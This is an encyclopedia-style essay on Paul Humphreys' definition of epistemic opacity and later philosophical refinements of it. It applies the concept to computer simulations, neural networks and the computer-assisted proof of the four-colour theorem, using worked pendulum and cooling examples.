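# Epistemic opacity: Humphreys' definition and its use for simulations and neural networks

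## How computer simulation raised the question

In the philosophy of science, a process such as a long computation is epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all the parts of it that matter for knowledge. Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a British philosopher of science at the University of Virginia, developed the concept of epistemic opacity for computer simulations in a 2004 book and a 2009 paper. Philosophers have since applied it to neural networks, the systems behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* calls Humphreys' 2009 definition the earliest and most frequently cited one in that debate. The concept concerns a common situation in scientific work, in which a researcher has to decide whether to believe a number from a machine although no one could retrace the calculation.

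### From equations to a run

A computer simulation begins with a model, a simplified mathematical description of a system such as a storm, a galaxy or a cooling cup of coffee. In the physical sciences, the model mostly consists of equations for how the system changes from moment to moment. Some equations have a known analytic solution, a formula that gives the state of the system at any time. For many others, nobody has found such a formula, or none exists. In those cases, a programmer replaces the continuous change with small steps, and a computer works through them one after another.

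The coffee is a simple example of step-by-step calculation, although its equation can also be solved exactly. Suppose the cup is at 90 degrees in a room at 20 degrees and cools at a rate of one tenth of the temperature difference per minute. Calculating one minute at a time, one subtracts 7 degrees, then 6.3, then 5.67, and reaches about 44.4 degrees after ten steps. The exact formula gives about 45.8. Using half-minute steps gives 45.1, which is closer but takes twice as many steps. Anyone can check the ten subtractions with a pencil, but a climate model performs the same kind of calculation for many variables at every point of a grid covering the globe, which is far too much to check by hand.

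The gap between 44.4 and 45.8 is typical of the method. *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stresses that a machine that works in steps does not, strictly speaking, solve the original equations but approximates their values to a degree of accuracy that the scientists accept or hope for. The programming language and the computer can also change the numbers. An older version of the entry describes how the program runs. It takes in the values of all the system's variables at time t, calculates the state at t+1 from them, then the state at t+2 from that, and so on. Scientists often display the resulting series as images that resemble the readings of an instrument.

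The output of a simulation still needs interpretation. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) distinguishes between output, outcome and result, using HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, as his example. The output is the bare data, such as the number 0.44. The outcome is what that number says about the model's state, for example that the average sea level in the model rises by 0.44 metres over a certain period. The result is what scientists conclude about the real world, for example that a given path of emissions would raise the sea by about that much. An error in the program can make the outcome wrong, whereas a flaw in the model, such as a missing ocean process, can make only the result wrong, because the outcome is still true of the model.

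Instead of starting from equations of this kind, the programmer of an agent-based simulation gives each of many individuals a few local rules and lets them act. Such simulations are common in the social sciences. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation (1971) puts squares of two colours on a chessboard, each with a preference for neighbours of its own colour, and even mild preferences produce a fully divided board. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, notes that Schelling's first versions needed no computer, whereas almost all present simulations go far beyond what an unaided person can do. He also thought such models different in kind from older modelling, because the large-scale pattern often appears only when the simulation is run, and researchers may need new descriptions to capture it.

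Monte Carlo simulations, which played a large part in the early history of computer simulation, use chance to calculate. For example, one can estimate π by dropping small objects at random on a square with a circle that just fits inside it. The share that lands in the circle will be close to π divided by 4, so 785 hits in a thousand drops give 3.14 for π. Some philosophers deny that this is simulation at all, because dropping the objects does not imitate any system under study. The label matters little for the question of opacity, because a long Monte Carlo calculation is as hard to follow step by step as a long weather forecast.

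Humphreys held that code has the disposition to produce a simulation on a suitable machine, but becomes one only while it runs. When he called simulations opaque, he therefore meant primarily the process over time that leads from the model to the output, not the text of the program. A programmer may know every line and still be unable to follow what happens when the machine executes the lines a billion times.

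### Neural networks, weights and training

A neural network is also a computation, but people develop it differently. It consists of many simple units, called neurons after the cells of the brain. *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, an article in Nautilus, describes units arranged in layers, each of which turns many numerical inputs into a single numerical output and passes it on to one or more other units. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how much the first unit's output counts for the second. Suppose a unit receives the values 2 and 3 over connections with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Then it applies a simple fixed rule, such as passing on positive sums and replacing negative ones with zero. Under this rule, it passes on 0.4. If the second weight were −0.5, the sum would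 be negative and the unit would pass on zero. Once the engineers have settled the network's layout and the rule, the weights alone determine what it computes.

To write an ordinary program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, programmers would have to state the rules for telling them apart. To train a neural network to do this, they instead write a program that adjusts the network's weights. The program starts from more or less random weights, feeds in photographs for which the right answer is known, measures how far the network's output is from that answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After a very large number of these corrections, the network gives good answers, at least on the examples. The programmers wrote the correction procedure and know it line by line, but they did not choose the individual weights. If the weights amount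 to a rule about cats and dogs, the programmers have to discover it afterwards.

The number of weights adds to the difficulty. An older paper on networks in psychology, *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, describes networks with dozens or hundreds of units and hundreds or thousands of connections ("connectionist" was then the usual word for such models). Nautilus describes networks with millions of units, and large language models now have billions of weights.

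Simulations and trained networks also differ in what their makers know beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists mostly use simulations where they have an established theory and some grasp of the causes, and machine learning where they do not know the causal relations or where none exist. Researchers sometimes combine the two. Clouds, for example, are too small for the grid of a climate model, and some researchers have tried using a neural network in place of the missing equations. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh, whose case studies the encyclopedia reports, doubts that such a network is as reliable as a model based on physical principles.

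### Humphreys' texts, 1994 to 2009

Humphreys had been writing about simulation since at least 1990, when he defined it as the use of computers to explore mathematical models that analytic methods cannot handle. His essay "Numerical experimentation" followed in 1994, in a collection in honour of the philosopher Patrick Suppes. It is not settled how much of the later concept of opacity this essay contains. Beisbart treats it as earlier work that Humphreys drew on for the account of opacity in his 2004 book. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* also looks there for the concept's beginnings, but its author had not been able to read the piece. In 2009, Humphreys referred to it on a different point, how researchers can use simulations like experiments.

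If a post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) is right, Humphreys saw about thirty years ago that the debates about Monte Carlo simulations had a bearing on connectionist models. Physicists could not follow some of their Monte Carlo simulations in practice either, but they used them anyway. A network may therefore be useful even if it is a large, inscrutable table of numbers. This doesn't show that the network can be trusted. Physicists had reasons to trust their simulations, and anyone who wants to trust a network still needs separate reasons to do so.

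The wider thesis of *Extending Ourselves: Computational Science, Empiricism, and Scientific Method* (2004), as Thagard sums it up in his review, is that computation extends human calculation as instruments extend human observation. Humphreys discusses opacity on pages 147 to 151 as a drawback of this extension, writing that in many simulations "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". He also described the opposite condition, which Greif quotes as Humphreys' notion of transparency. A process is transparent to someone who can break it down, from input to output, into steps that are methodologically acceptable one by one and in combination, which is easy to do for the coffee calculation.

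Thagard found two sources of opacity in the book. A computation may run too fast for humans to follow in detail, or there may be no explicit algorithm that links inputs to outputs. He remarked that the connectionist models of the 1980s had produced somewhat opaque results by biologically implausible means, including backpropagation, a method for calculating which way to shift each weight. He thought that newer models, closer to the structure of the brain, had escaped the problem. But backpropagation became the field's standard method for training large networks, and the complaint about opaque results returned.

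Humphreys' 2009 paper appeared in *Synthese* (volume 169, pages 615 to 626) as a reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulation raises few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys put opacity first among four issues he considered new. The others were how researchers apply a computed representation to a real system, the time a simulation takes to run, and the difference between what is possible in principle and what people can do in practice. In the book he had used a single term, "epistemically opaque", but he now distinguished a weaker sense from a stronger one.

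### The anthropocentric predicament

For Humphreys, all four issues belong to a larger change. Philosophers had always treated science as something that humans do and whose results humans possess. He cites the titles of the classics as evidence: Locke wrote about human understanding, Berkeley and Hume about human knowledge and human nature. Computational science pushes humans away from the centre. In a growing number of fields, he wrote, there are now "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". That is a strong phrase for a machine that steps through equations, because the machine is an authority only on what follows from the equations, not on whether they fit the storm. But the problem Humphreys raised does not depend on the phrase. He called it the anthropocentric predicament: how can humans understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities?

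Humphreys expected the objection that humans have always had to understand the world from their own limited point of view. He answered that earlier theories and models were made by humans and suited to human minds, whereas the people who build a simulation have to balance the requirements of the machine against the needs of its users. He saw connections with radio telescopes, whose output other instruments must process before a person can interpret it, and with computer-assisted proofs, which had already unsettled mathematicians. But he denied that the new problems reduce to the old ones.

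Humphreys also did not think the division of labour explained the change. Organisers of large calculations had split the work among many people long before electronic computers. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes the mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony had teams of human calculators draw up during the French Revolution. Each calculator needed to understand only a single step, but the mathematician in charge could, at least in principle, check every step. Humphreys put the turning point in the mid-1940s, when physicists first ran Monte Carlo methods on electronic machines and John Mauchly suggested using the early computer ENIAC for more than routine arithmetic. Before then, he argued, theoretical science could not automate the path from theory to application so thoroughly that parts of it became completely inaccessible to humans.

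How much this matters depends on who does the science. Humphreys distinguished a hybrid scenario, in which humans deal with science that machines carry out at least in part, from an automated scenario, in which machines carry out all of it. The Aeon essay *More-than-human science* gives examples of the hybrid scenario, and in each of them people chose the question and used the answer. Human mathematicians did the computations for the first American space flights, but computers did most of them by the time of the lunar missions. Physicists searching for the Higgs boson needed simulations to know what to look for. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts how proteins fold.

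Humphreys found the automated scenario more philosophically interesting than the hybrid one, but set it aside because he expected science to remain hybrid in the near term. This choice shapes his treatment of opacity. In the hybrid scenario, people must still interpret the machine's results and decide what to do with them, so it matters whether they can follow the computation. It would not matter in a fully automated science, where human cognitive abilities could be ignored.

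Humphreys gave his two definitions for this hybrid case. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the parts one must know for some knowledge-related purpose. It is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible for the agent to know them all. Humphreys believed that most processes in computational science are opaque to humans in the second, stronger sense. He wrote that the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them.

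## The definition, term by term

For Humphreys, a process is opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". With E(P) for the set of these elements in a process P, the 2009 definition becomes:

P is opaque to X at t ⟺ there is an element e in E(P) that X does not know at t.

P is transparent to X at t if X knows every member of E(P) at t. The definition also applies outside computing. It fits a bank's lending procedure as well as a simulation, and Humphreys illustrates it with a mathematical proof.

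### Process, agent, time and "all"

For a simulation, the process is the run, not the program's text, so only the run can be opaque. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (posted in 2020, published in 2024), Iñaki San Pedro adds that equations, theorems and algorithms are not opaque in themselves. The same program can produce some runs that are opaque and others that are not. If it follows a pendulum for ten time steps, a patient person can check the whole run. If the user changes one number and asks for a billion steps, nobody can check it all alone. People also call programs and methods opaque, and Beisbart accommodates this usage. He first defines opacity for a single application of a method, then calls the method as opaque as its typical applications. An opaque method can therefore have exceptions, such as a run from starting conditions for which an exact formula exists.

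The words "relative to X" make opacity a relation, so "This run is opaque" is incomplete, like "Anna is taller". Zednik (2019) stresses in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that a computing system is never opaque in itself, only to someone. He illustrates this with a system that estimates loan risk, using six roles from Tomsett and colleagues (2018). A teller enters the applicant's data, an officer uses the output to help make a decision, and the applicant is affected by that decision. Earlier customers supplied the training data, developers built the system, and auditors examine it. The developers may know every line of the training program while the applicant does not know which data the bank used.

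Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, use the example of a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who already knows how it works may take its result as a single step and ignore what happens inside. If she also knows the processor's other basic circuits, she can write a machine-code program that prints "hello world" and justify every step of its execution. The run is not opaque to her, although it is to most people who read the words on the screen. Humphreys' proof example is similar, since one mathematician may count a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. X therefore seems to enter the definition twice, because both the knowledge and the list of relevant elements can vary with the person. E(P, X) would be more exact, but the shorter form will do here.

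*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) suggests that only some opacity is relative to an agent. It notes that opacity "can also be perspectival, arising only for some users of an algorithm". The paper uses Humphreys' 2004 wording, in which most steps are closed to inspection and no agent appears. Under his 2009 definition, opacity is always relative to some agent X.

The clause "at t" means that opacity can change over time. San Pedro points out that a process can be opaque to someone at one time and fully transparent to her later, as her knowledge improves. A run can also become opaque again to a programmer who understood every step last year but has since forgotten half of them. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, treats t as a deadline. He defines opacity as the inability to follow the steps "in a timely manner", so tomorrow's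 weather forecast is opaque if checking its steps takes a month.

In 2009, Humphreys defined essential opacity, the kind that X's nature makes permanent, without reference to time. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes a 2011 restatement in which he added "at time t". The difference is small as long as X's nature stays the same, as San Pedro assumes, but it could matter if X is a machine that its owners upgrade.

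The word "all" sets a very high standard for transparency. A process with a thousand relevant steps is opaque to someone who knows 999 of them. The later definition therefore covers far more cases than Humphreys' 2004 wording, which referred to "most steps". Under the later definition, nearly every process is opaque to someone. The ten-step pendulum run is opaque to anyone who has not looked at it, and making coffee is opaque to a guest in the next room.

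Beisbart objects that a person may not know something simply because she never tried to find out. He argues that her ignorance is due to opacity only if there is an obstacle to knowing, so he defines opacity as a difficulty in knowing rather than a lack of knowledge. Humphreys could answer that his stronger notion, essential opacity, includes such an obstacle. That is a fair answer, but it means that the basic definition gives only the form of a claim. Calling a run opaque becomes informative once the speaker has said to whom it is opaque and which elements that person would have to know. Even then, the claim need not be a criticism. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) still cites the 2009 definition as the classic one, but it calls for "justification to an extent" of automated decisions, not full transparency.

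### Groups, machines and the average scientist

Humphreys did not restrict X to individuals, since he denied that any person or group could follow most computations in science. He saw a parallel with social epistemology, the study of how people share and divide knowledge, where a team can verify a result that no member fully understands. But he did not explain what it takes for a group to know something. Suppose ten people each check a different step of the ten-step run. The run is opaque to each of them. It is transparent to the group if a group knows whatever at least one member knows, but opaque to the group if a single member has to know all the steps.

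The choice of reading matters for long runs. At one minute per step and eight hours a day, one person would need about 5,700 years to check a billion steps. Ten thousand people could do it in about 208 days if the computer had stored every intermediate value, because nobody would have to wait for a colleague's result. So a group could know all billion steps on the generous reading of group knowledge. Humphreys' claim about groups holds only on the stricter reading or for much longer computations, such as those in large simulations.

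X might also be a machine. Durán and Formanek read the agent in the 2009 definition as a generic one and bring in human limits only for essential opacity. If a computer that records all its steps thereby knows them, its own runs are transparent to it. Beisbart raises the more difficult case of a scientist and her computer as one combined agent, an idea he finds in Humphreys' 2004 book and in the work of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. He leaves the matter open but sees some merit in the reply that we must keep the two apart when we ask how humans relate to simulations. The reply seems right for Humphreys' hybrid scenario, because the scientist still has to decide whether to believe the output, and a record of a billion steps helps her only as far as she can consult it.

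Writers often call something opaque without saying to whom. Humphreys himself did so when he argued, against Frigg and Reiss, that exact solutions would remove the opacity between a model and its application. Such remarks are nearly always true and hardly worth making if they mean "opaque to someone", but they are very strong if they mean "opaque to everyone". Beisbart says that Boge and Grünke generalise over agents in this way when they define "fundamental opacity" in *Computer Simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon*.

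Beisbart's own proposal lies between these extremes. When no agent is named, he takes opacity to mean opacity to a human being, or to a scientist, with average abilities. He admits that "average" is vague but thinks this is harmless, because simulations exceed human abilities wherever one draws the line. His own definition assumes that the scientists have programmed the simulation and run it for the first time. They know its variables, the model and the details of the program, but have not yet run it often enough to learn how it behaves. Whatever is hard for them to know will be at least as hard for laypeople.

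Schliesser instead takes X to be the decision-maker or whoever is responsible. The same simulation run can therefore be opaque under one proposal but not the other. If a minister orders an evacuation because of a flood forecast, the forecast may be opaque to her even though hydrologists could have checked it. It makes sense to use the average scientist when assessing a method, and the decision-maker when asking who can answer for its use.

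### Degrees of opacity and the pendulum

In ordinary speech, one thing can be more opaque than another, but Humphreys' definition does not include degrees. He remarked in a footnote that readers could easily construct definitions of "partially" and "fully" opaque for themselves. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adopts Kempt's (2024) definition of opacity as "the degree of unknown elements in a machine". Unlike Humphreys' definition, this one does not mention an agent, although the paper adds, following Jenna Burrell, that opacity can depend on users as well as systems.

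A process is fully opaque to X if X knows none of its relevant elements, and partially opaque if X knows some but not all of them. Dividing the number of unknown relevant elements by the total number of relevant elements gives a degree of opacity between 0 and 1.

For example, a program can calculate where a pendulum about 98 centimetres long will be one second after it is released at 60 degrees from the vertical. At each step, the program works out a new speed from the current angle and then a new angle from that speed. With ten steps of a tenth of a second, the pendulum ends up at 60.6 degrees on the other side, slightly higher than it started, which no real pendulum could do. With a billion steps of a billionth of a second, the answer is 58.9 degrees, which is correct to the first decimal, but the calculation is harder to follow.

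Suppose that every time step is a relevant element and that a person knows a step once they have worked through it. A user sees only the final angle on a screen. A student has worked through six steps of each run by Monday, then continues for a week at one step per minute, eight hours a day.

| Agent and time | Run of ten steps | Run of a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| User, Monday | 0 known, opaque (degree 1) | 0 known, opaque (degree 1) |
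| Student, Monday | 6 known, opaque (degree 0.4) | 6 known, opaque (degree just under 1) |
| Student, a week later | 10 known, transparent (degree 0) | about 3,400 known, opaque (degree 0.999997) |

On Monday, the yes-or-no definition puts the user and the student in the same category, although the student is more than halfway through the short run. The degrees distinguish them, but even a precise-looking figure such as 0.999997 depends entirely on which elements one includes in E(P). If the only relevant element is the rule that the program repeats, a student who has understood the rule knows everything relevant about both runs, and the degree is 0 in each case.

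San Pedro offers no such fraction. He argues for degrees by comparing cases. A process need not be equally opaque to one person at two times, or to two people at the same time, and two processes need not be equally opaque to one person. These comparisons show only that people can lack more or less of the relevant knowledge, which a defender of the yes-or-no definition can accept. San Pedro argues that Humphreys' wording doesn't rule out degrees and that they are useful for describing what scientists do. He doesn't settle whether anyone could measure them, or whether the measure would be subjective. In his view, scientists may be able to reduce the opacity of an essentially opaque process, but not to zero. Beisbart, who also favours degrees, calls something simply opaque if it is more opaque than a standard set by the context.

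San Pedro has a pendulum of his own, which he uses to argue that scientists can reduce opacity by changing the process. Its equation of motion is

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where θ is the angle from the vertical, g the acceleration due to gravity and L the length. Standard methods do not solve this equation, he writes, so a computer has to approximate the motion step by step. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. An expert who knows this can replace one with the other, and the new equation has an exact solution,

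θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t),

where θ₀ is the angle at release. San Pedro counts the route to this formula as fully transparent, because it needs only standard mathematics. He concludes that simulations are not necessarily opaque, since expert knowledge can reduce the opacity and sometimes remove it.

San Pedro acknowledges that approximations add uncertainty about the model. If someone releases the 98-centimetre pendulum at 5 degrees, the formula is still right to within two hundredths of a degree after ten seconds. If they release it at 60 degrees, the formula puts it at 59 degrees after ten seconds, when it is really at 23 degrees on the opposite side.

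San Pedro also expects the objection that a problem with an exact solution no longer needs a computer simulation. He replies that "simulation" can mean the whole practice of choosing a model, simplifying it, calculating and displaying the results, and that the small-swing version still qualifies in this sense. He adds that calculating values from a formula is much the same as solving an equation numerically, only shorter. This last reply creates a difficulty for him, because a calculator also finds a cosine by a procedure that its user rarely knows, so having a formula is not enough for transparency. The contrast between the two equations is also less sharp than he makes it, since mathematicians can solve the equation for large swings exactly too, using the less familiar elliptic functions.

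The more basic problem is that the definition concerns a particular process. An expert who finds a transparent process P′ has learned nothing about the elements of P, and anyone interested in large swings still has to rely on P or something equally complicated. So the scientists in the example avoid an opaque process without making it less opaque. San Pedro considers the possibility that the opacity merely moves to the expert knowledge, as when a user applies the small-angle rule without knowing why it holds. He thinks learning could remove opacity of this sort.

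### Input, procedure and output

Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, propose a definition specifically for algorithms. They object that Humphreys never explains what knowing is, and argue that a definition for algorithms should reflect how algorithms are built. A standard textbook describes an algorithm as a procedure that turns an input into an output. On their definition, an algorithm is opaque to an agent at a time if the agent then lacks an epistemic justification for the input, the procedure or the output. Lacking any one of these is enough, just as failing to know one epistemically relevant element is enough under Humphreys' definition.

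Their example is a neural network that recognises faces. It can be opaque to a user because she does not know which images it was trained on. They call this opacity of the input, where "input" means the training images and not the picture she has just entered. The network can also be opaque because she does not know what happens in its inner layers, for instance what a convolution is (an operation that applies the same small filter across the whole image). Finally, its output can conflict with what she already believes, as when she knows that two photographs show the same person and the network classifies them as different people. Each gap can in principle occur alone, but they expect to find a mixture in most real systems.

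Kubyshkina and Petrolo also state the definition in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief:

algorithm x is opaque ⟺ ¬K(input) ∨ ¬□(procedure) ∨ ¬B(output).

The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". K stands for knowing the input data, □ for having evidence for the procedure, and B for believing the output. K requires the data to be present in every situation the agent considers possible. □ requires only one body of evidence that supports the procedure, even if other evidence counts against it. B requires the output to hold in every situation that remains once the agent has combined as much of her evidence as she can without contradiction.

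A year later, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023), in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, admitted that this system idealised the justification of inputs and outputs too much and did not represent how the three parts are connected. Their new version deals with classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. In their example, a user gives a cat photograph to a classifier that identifies dogs by head shape, nose shape and whisker length. Only the cat's head shape matches. The user has a justification for the output as long as she does not disbelieve it. If the classifier calls the cat a dog, she disbelieves it, and the classifier counts as opaque to her.

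The 2022 definition improves on Humphreys' by giving a fixed list of three places to look for opacity. The list includes the training data, which someone who thinks only of computational steps could easily leave out, and it lets a user who calls a system opaque say which part she means. The condition on outputs is harder to accept. Suppose a programmer has typed a plus for a minus in the ten-step pendulum program, and the student works through every step, finds the mistake and rejects the answer. She knows the whole process, including why it went wrong, but the algorithm is opaque to her under the 2022 definition because she does not believe its output.

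The definition also has a drawback, which is that it ignores the length of a computation, Humphreys' reason for calling simulations opaque. This is because it applies to algorithms, whereas Humphreys' definition applies to processes. For Kubyshkina and Petrolo, having evidence for a procedure means understanding a particular way of getting from the input to the output. The student understands the pendulum program in this way whether it takes ten steps or a billion. If she also knows the input and believes the answer, the algorithm is transparent to her in both cases.

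## Which elements count, and what it takes to know them

Whether the billion-step pendulum run is opaque to a student who understands its rule depends on which of its elements are relevant and what it takes to know them. Humphreys settled neither question. He addressed relevance only in a footnote, where he wrote that it depends on the type of process. Beisbart objects that the type of process cannot determine which elements are relevant, because people investigate the same process for different reasons. A technician who suspects a faulty memory chip and a forecaster who wants to know tomorrow's rainfall need to know different things about the same weather simulation.

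Beisbart also rejects letting the agent's interests decide which elements are relevant, because a process would then cease to be opaque to anyone who took no interest in it. A commuter who never wonders how the forecast was produced would have no relevant elements to know, and so would trivially know them all. This objection does not apply if relevance depends on a stated purpose, such as finding out whether the computation is correct, because the commuter cannot do that whether she cares to or not. A complete claim of opacity would then specify a purpose as well as an agent and a time. Zednik similarly lets the relevant elements of an AI system vary with what people in different roles have to do.

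The word "know" is just as unclear. To know an addition inside a computer, a person might have to know that it took place, what it contributed to the calculation, which numbers went in and came out, or whether the sum was right. Each reading gives a different concept of opacity.

### Large elements and small ones

One can divide a run into elements of almost any size. At the coarsest level, the billion-step pendulum run is a single computation that approximately solves an equation. One can also divide it into time steps, each time step into a sine and a few multiplications and additions, and each of these into operations on binary digits. Beisbart argues that Humphreys risks a dilemma here.

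Suppose the elements are ten stretches of a hundred million time steps each, and the program prints the angle at the end of every stretch. These elements seem relevant, but a user can read all ten outcomes off the screen, so the simulation is not opaque to her, contrary to what Humphreys claimed. Suppose instead that the elements are single additions. Nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, and if they are not, the simulation is again not opaque. Humphreys himself gave some support to this doubt. In 2004 he remarked that leaving out details can increase understanding, and in 2009 he compared simulations with scientific instruments, which researchers often use without knowing much about how they work.

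The large elements avoid opacity only because the user has to know so little about them. She knows that a stretch ended at 31 degrees, but not whether 31 degrees is the right value. If she has to vouch for that value, every addition in the stretch matters, because one wrong sum can make every later result wrong. So the dilemma comes as much from the vagueness of "know" as from the size of the elements. Humphreys hinted at what he meant by "know" when he wrote that simulations are opaque because "no human can examine and justify every element of the computational processes" behind the output. Examining and justifying a calculation more or less means checking it.

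### The run as an argument

Durán and Formanek build this idea into the definition. They compare the problem with an older one in mathematics. No one can go through all the natural numbers, so mathematicians need a special method, such as mathematical induction, to prove a claim about every number. In the early twentieth century, mathematicians argued about what justifies such methods. A long computation has finitely many steps, but still too many for a person to go through, so it raises a similar question.

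Durán and Formanek's repair starts with the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". A series of events, such as changing voltages in a chip, has causes and effects but nothing that counts for or against a belief. If a process does have elements that matter for knowledge, they reason, one can read it as a justification, an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion. For the pendulum program, the premises are the starting angle and the equation, the steps are the calculations, and the conclusion is the final angle. The relevant elements are the steps of this argument. They do not require the argument to be deductive or to follow a particular formal logic.

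They then replace "know" with two requirements, that X have access to the steps and be able to survey them. X lacks access if the computer produces and discards intermediate values faster than X can follow, or if X's memory is too small to hold them. Even a complete printout would not be enough, because X would still have to check each step against the rules. They call a justification surveyable if it has finite length and X can check it in finite time. In the resulting definition, a process is opaque to X at t if X "doesn't have access to and can't survey all of the steps of the justification".

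The definition has to be read charitably. Taken literally, it requires that access and surveyability both be missing, so a stored record of a billion steps would end the opacity. It is clear from their argument that either failure is sufficient. "Finite" also has to mean more than "not infinite", since every run that ends has finitely many steps. They add that how much X can manage depends on X, which rules out a billion steps for one person, who would need 5,700 years.

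The "hello world" program shows how the repair handles the size of elements. A programmer who understands the half-adder may count its result as one step, so the number of steps in the run depends on what she can already justify. The same knowledge makes each step in a climate simulation larger, but far too many steps remain.

Beisbart condenses the proposal into one condition, that a process of justification is opaque if and only if nobody can check its correctness by hand. He grants that this avoids his dilemma. Nobody can check the whole of a climate simulation by hand, however one divides it. If one divides it into a few large computations, nobody can check any of them. If one divides it into single additions, a person can check any one of them but not all of them.

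### Surveyability and the four-colour theorem

The idea of surveyability comes from a dispute over the proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. The mathematicians Appel and Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with what they described as an unprecedented use of computers.

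The proof assumes that some map needs five colours, takes the smallest such map and derives a contradiction. According to Womack's *The Crucial Role of Proof* (1993), the mathematicians needed a list of configurations, or small arrangements of regions, at least one of which must occur in the map. They also had to show that every configuration on the list is reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. Alfred Kempe had tried this in 1879 with just four configurations, a region with two, three, four or five neighbours, but his argument failed for the region with five.

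Appel and Haken's list had 1,478 configurations. Their program tested each one by generating all its possible colourings, which took more than 1,200 hours of computing time in total. One case that Womack mentions had 199,291 colourings, and a person checking one a minute, eight hours a day, would need 415 days to finish it. The referees checked by hand the argument that one of the configurations must always occur, but used a second program to check that all of them are reducible.

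The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem meant changing the concept of proof. He held that proofs are convincing, formalizable and surveyable, and that a surveyable proof is one mathematicians can check definitively for themselves. This proof was convincing and formalizable, but nobody could go through the computer's part of it in a lifetime. Tymoczko compared the situation to a planet where a genius named Simon fills gaps in his proofs by saying that he has verified the missing part but it is too long to give. Other mathematicians there accept this because he is so good. Their evidence is about Simon's abilities, and Tymoczko thought that mathematicians on Earth had the same sort of evidence about the computer. He concluded that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem a posteriori (from experience), as scientists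 know the outcome of an experiment.

Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, find that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step or doing the calculations by hand. They suggest using Bassler's (2006) distinction between local surveyability, the possibility of checking every step, and global surveyability, the possibility of seeing why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The referees could survey the proof only globally. They saw why the theorem follows if all 1,478 configurations are reducible, but they could not work through the tests themselves. Scientists are often in this position with a simulation, since they know why a correct run would approximate the solution of the equations but cannot check each step of the run.

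Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with its verification. He argued that a good mathematician's complex proof would not be a proof in some new sense just because Teller could not follow it, and that the same holds for a computer's proof that no mathematician can follow. The worry that the computer made an error is a worry about whether the proof is correct. Womack agrees with Teller. She separates whether something is a proof from whether anyone can recognise it as one, and adds that a person who lived long enough could in principle have done the computer's calculations.

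Durán and Formanek borrow their term from this debate, and their definition fits Teller's view better than Tymoczko's. They call a simulation run a justification although nobody can survey it, which makes sense only if something nobody can check can still be a justification. But they cannot accept Teller's further claim, reported by Beisbart, that Appel and Haken did survey all the configurations with the help of a computer. If that counts as surveying, a scientist can survey a simulation by having a second program check the first, and hardly any simulation is opaque. The definition therefore needs the condition that people do the checking by hand.

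It is less clear why checking by hand should matter so much. Secco and Pereira repeat Appel's recollection that an early audience for the proof split by age. People over forty could not believe that a computer's proof was correct, while people under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct. The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that mathematicians know the theorem only a posteriori, but thought that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a human's.

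*Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) proposes using the computer more. Mathematicians would prove that a positive answer from a certain program guarantees the theorem, have another program check this proof, and then run the first program once. Computer scientists have since written a complete formal proof of the theorem that a proof-checking program can verify. This gives people a better reason to accept the theorem, but still nobody can survey the calculations by hand. A result can therefore become more trustworthy without becoming less opaque in Durán and Formanek's sense.

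### Checking without understanding

Mathematicians can also accept a proof but remain dissatisfied because it does not show why the theorem is true. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) opens with this dissatisfaction and credits the new proof with important insights into graphs, the networks of points and lines that mathematicians use to represent maps. Beisbart makes a similar complaint about surveyability, after first raising a different one.

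He objects that Durán and Formanek merely restate the familiar task of verification, which is testing whether a program solves its equations correctly. People in the field know that nobody can verify a large simulation by hand, so programmers test their programs on problems with known solutions. The pendulum's programmer, for example, might simulate a release at 5 degrees and compare the output with the formula for small swings.

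This objection seems weak, because a definition is no worse for picking out a familiar difficulty. The tests also differ from a survey, since they give scientists reason to think that the program generally works, whereas a survey would establish that this particular run is correct. Opacity in Durán and Formanek's sense explains why scientists have to rely on tests instead. The objection is stronger against Humphreys' claim that opacity is a new philosophical issue, since specialists had written about the limits of verification long before 2009.

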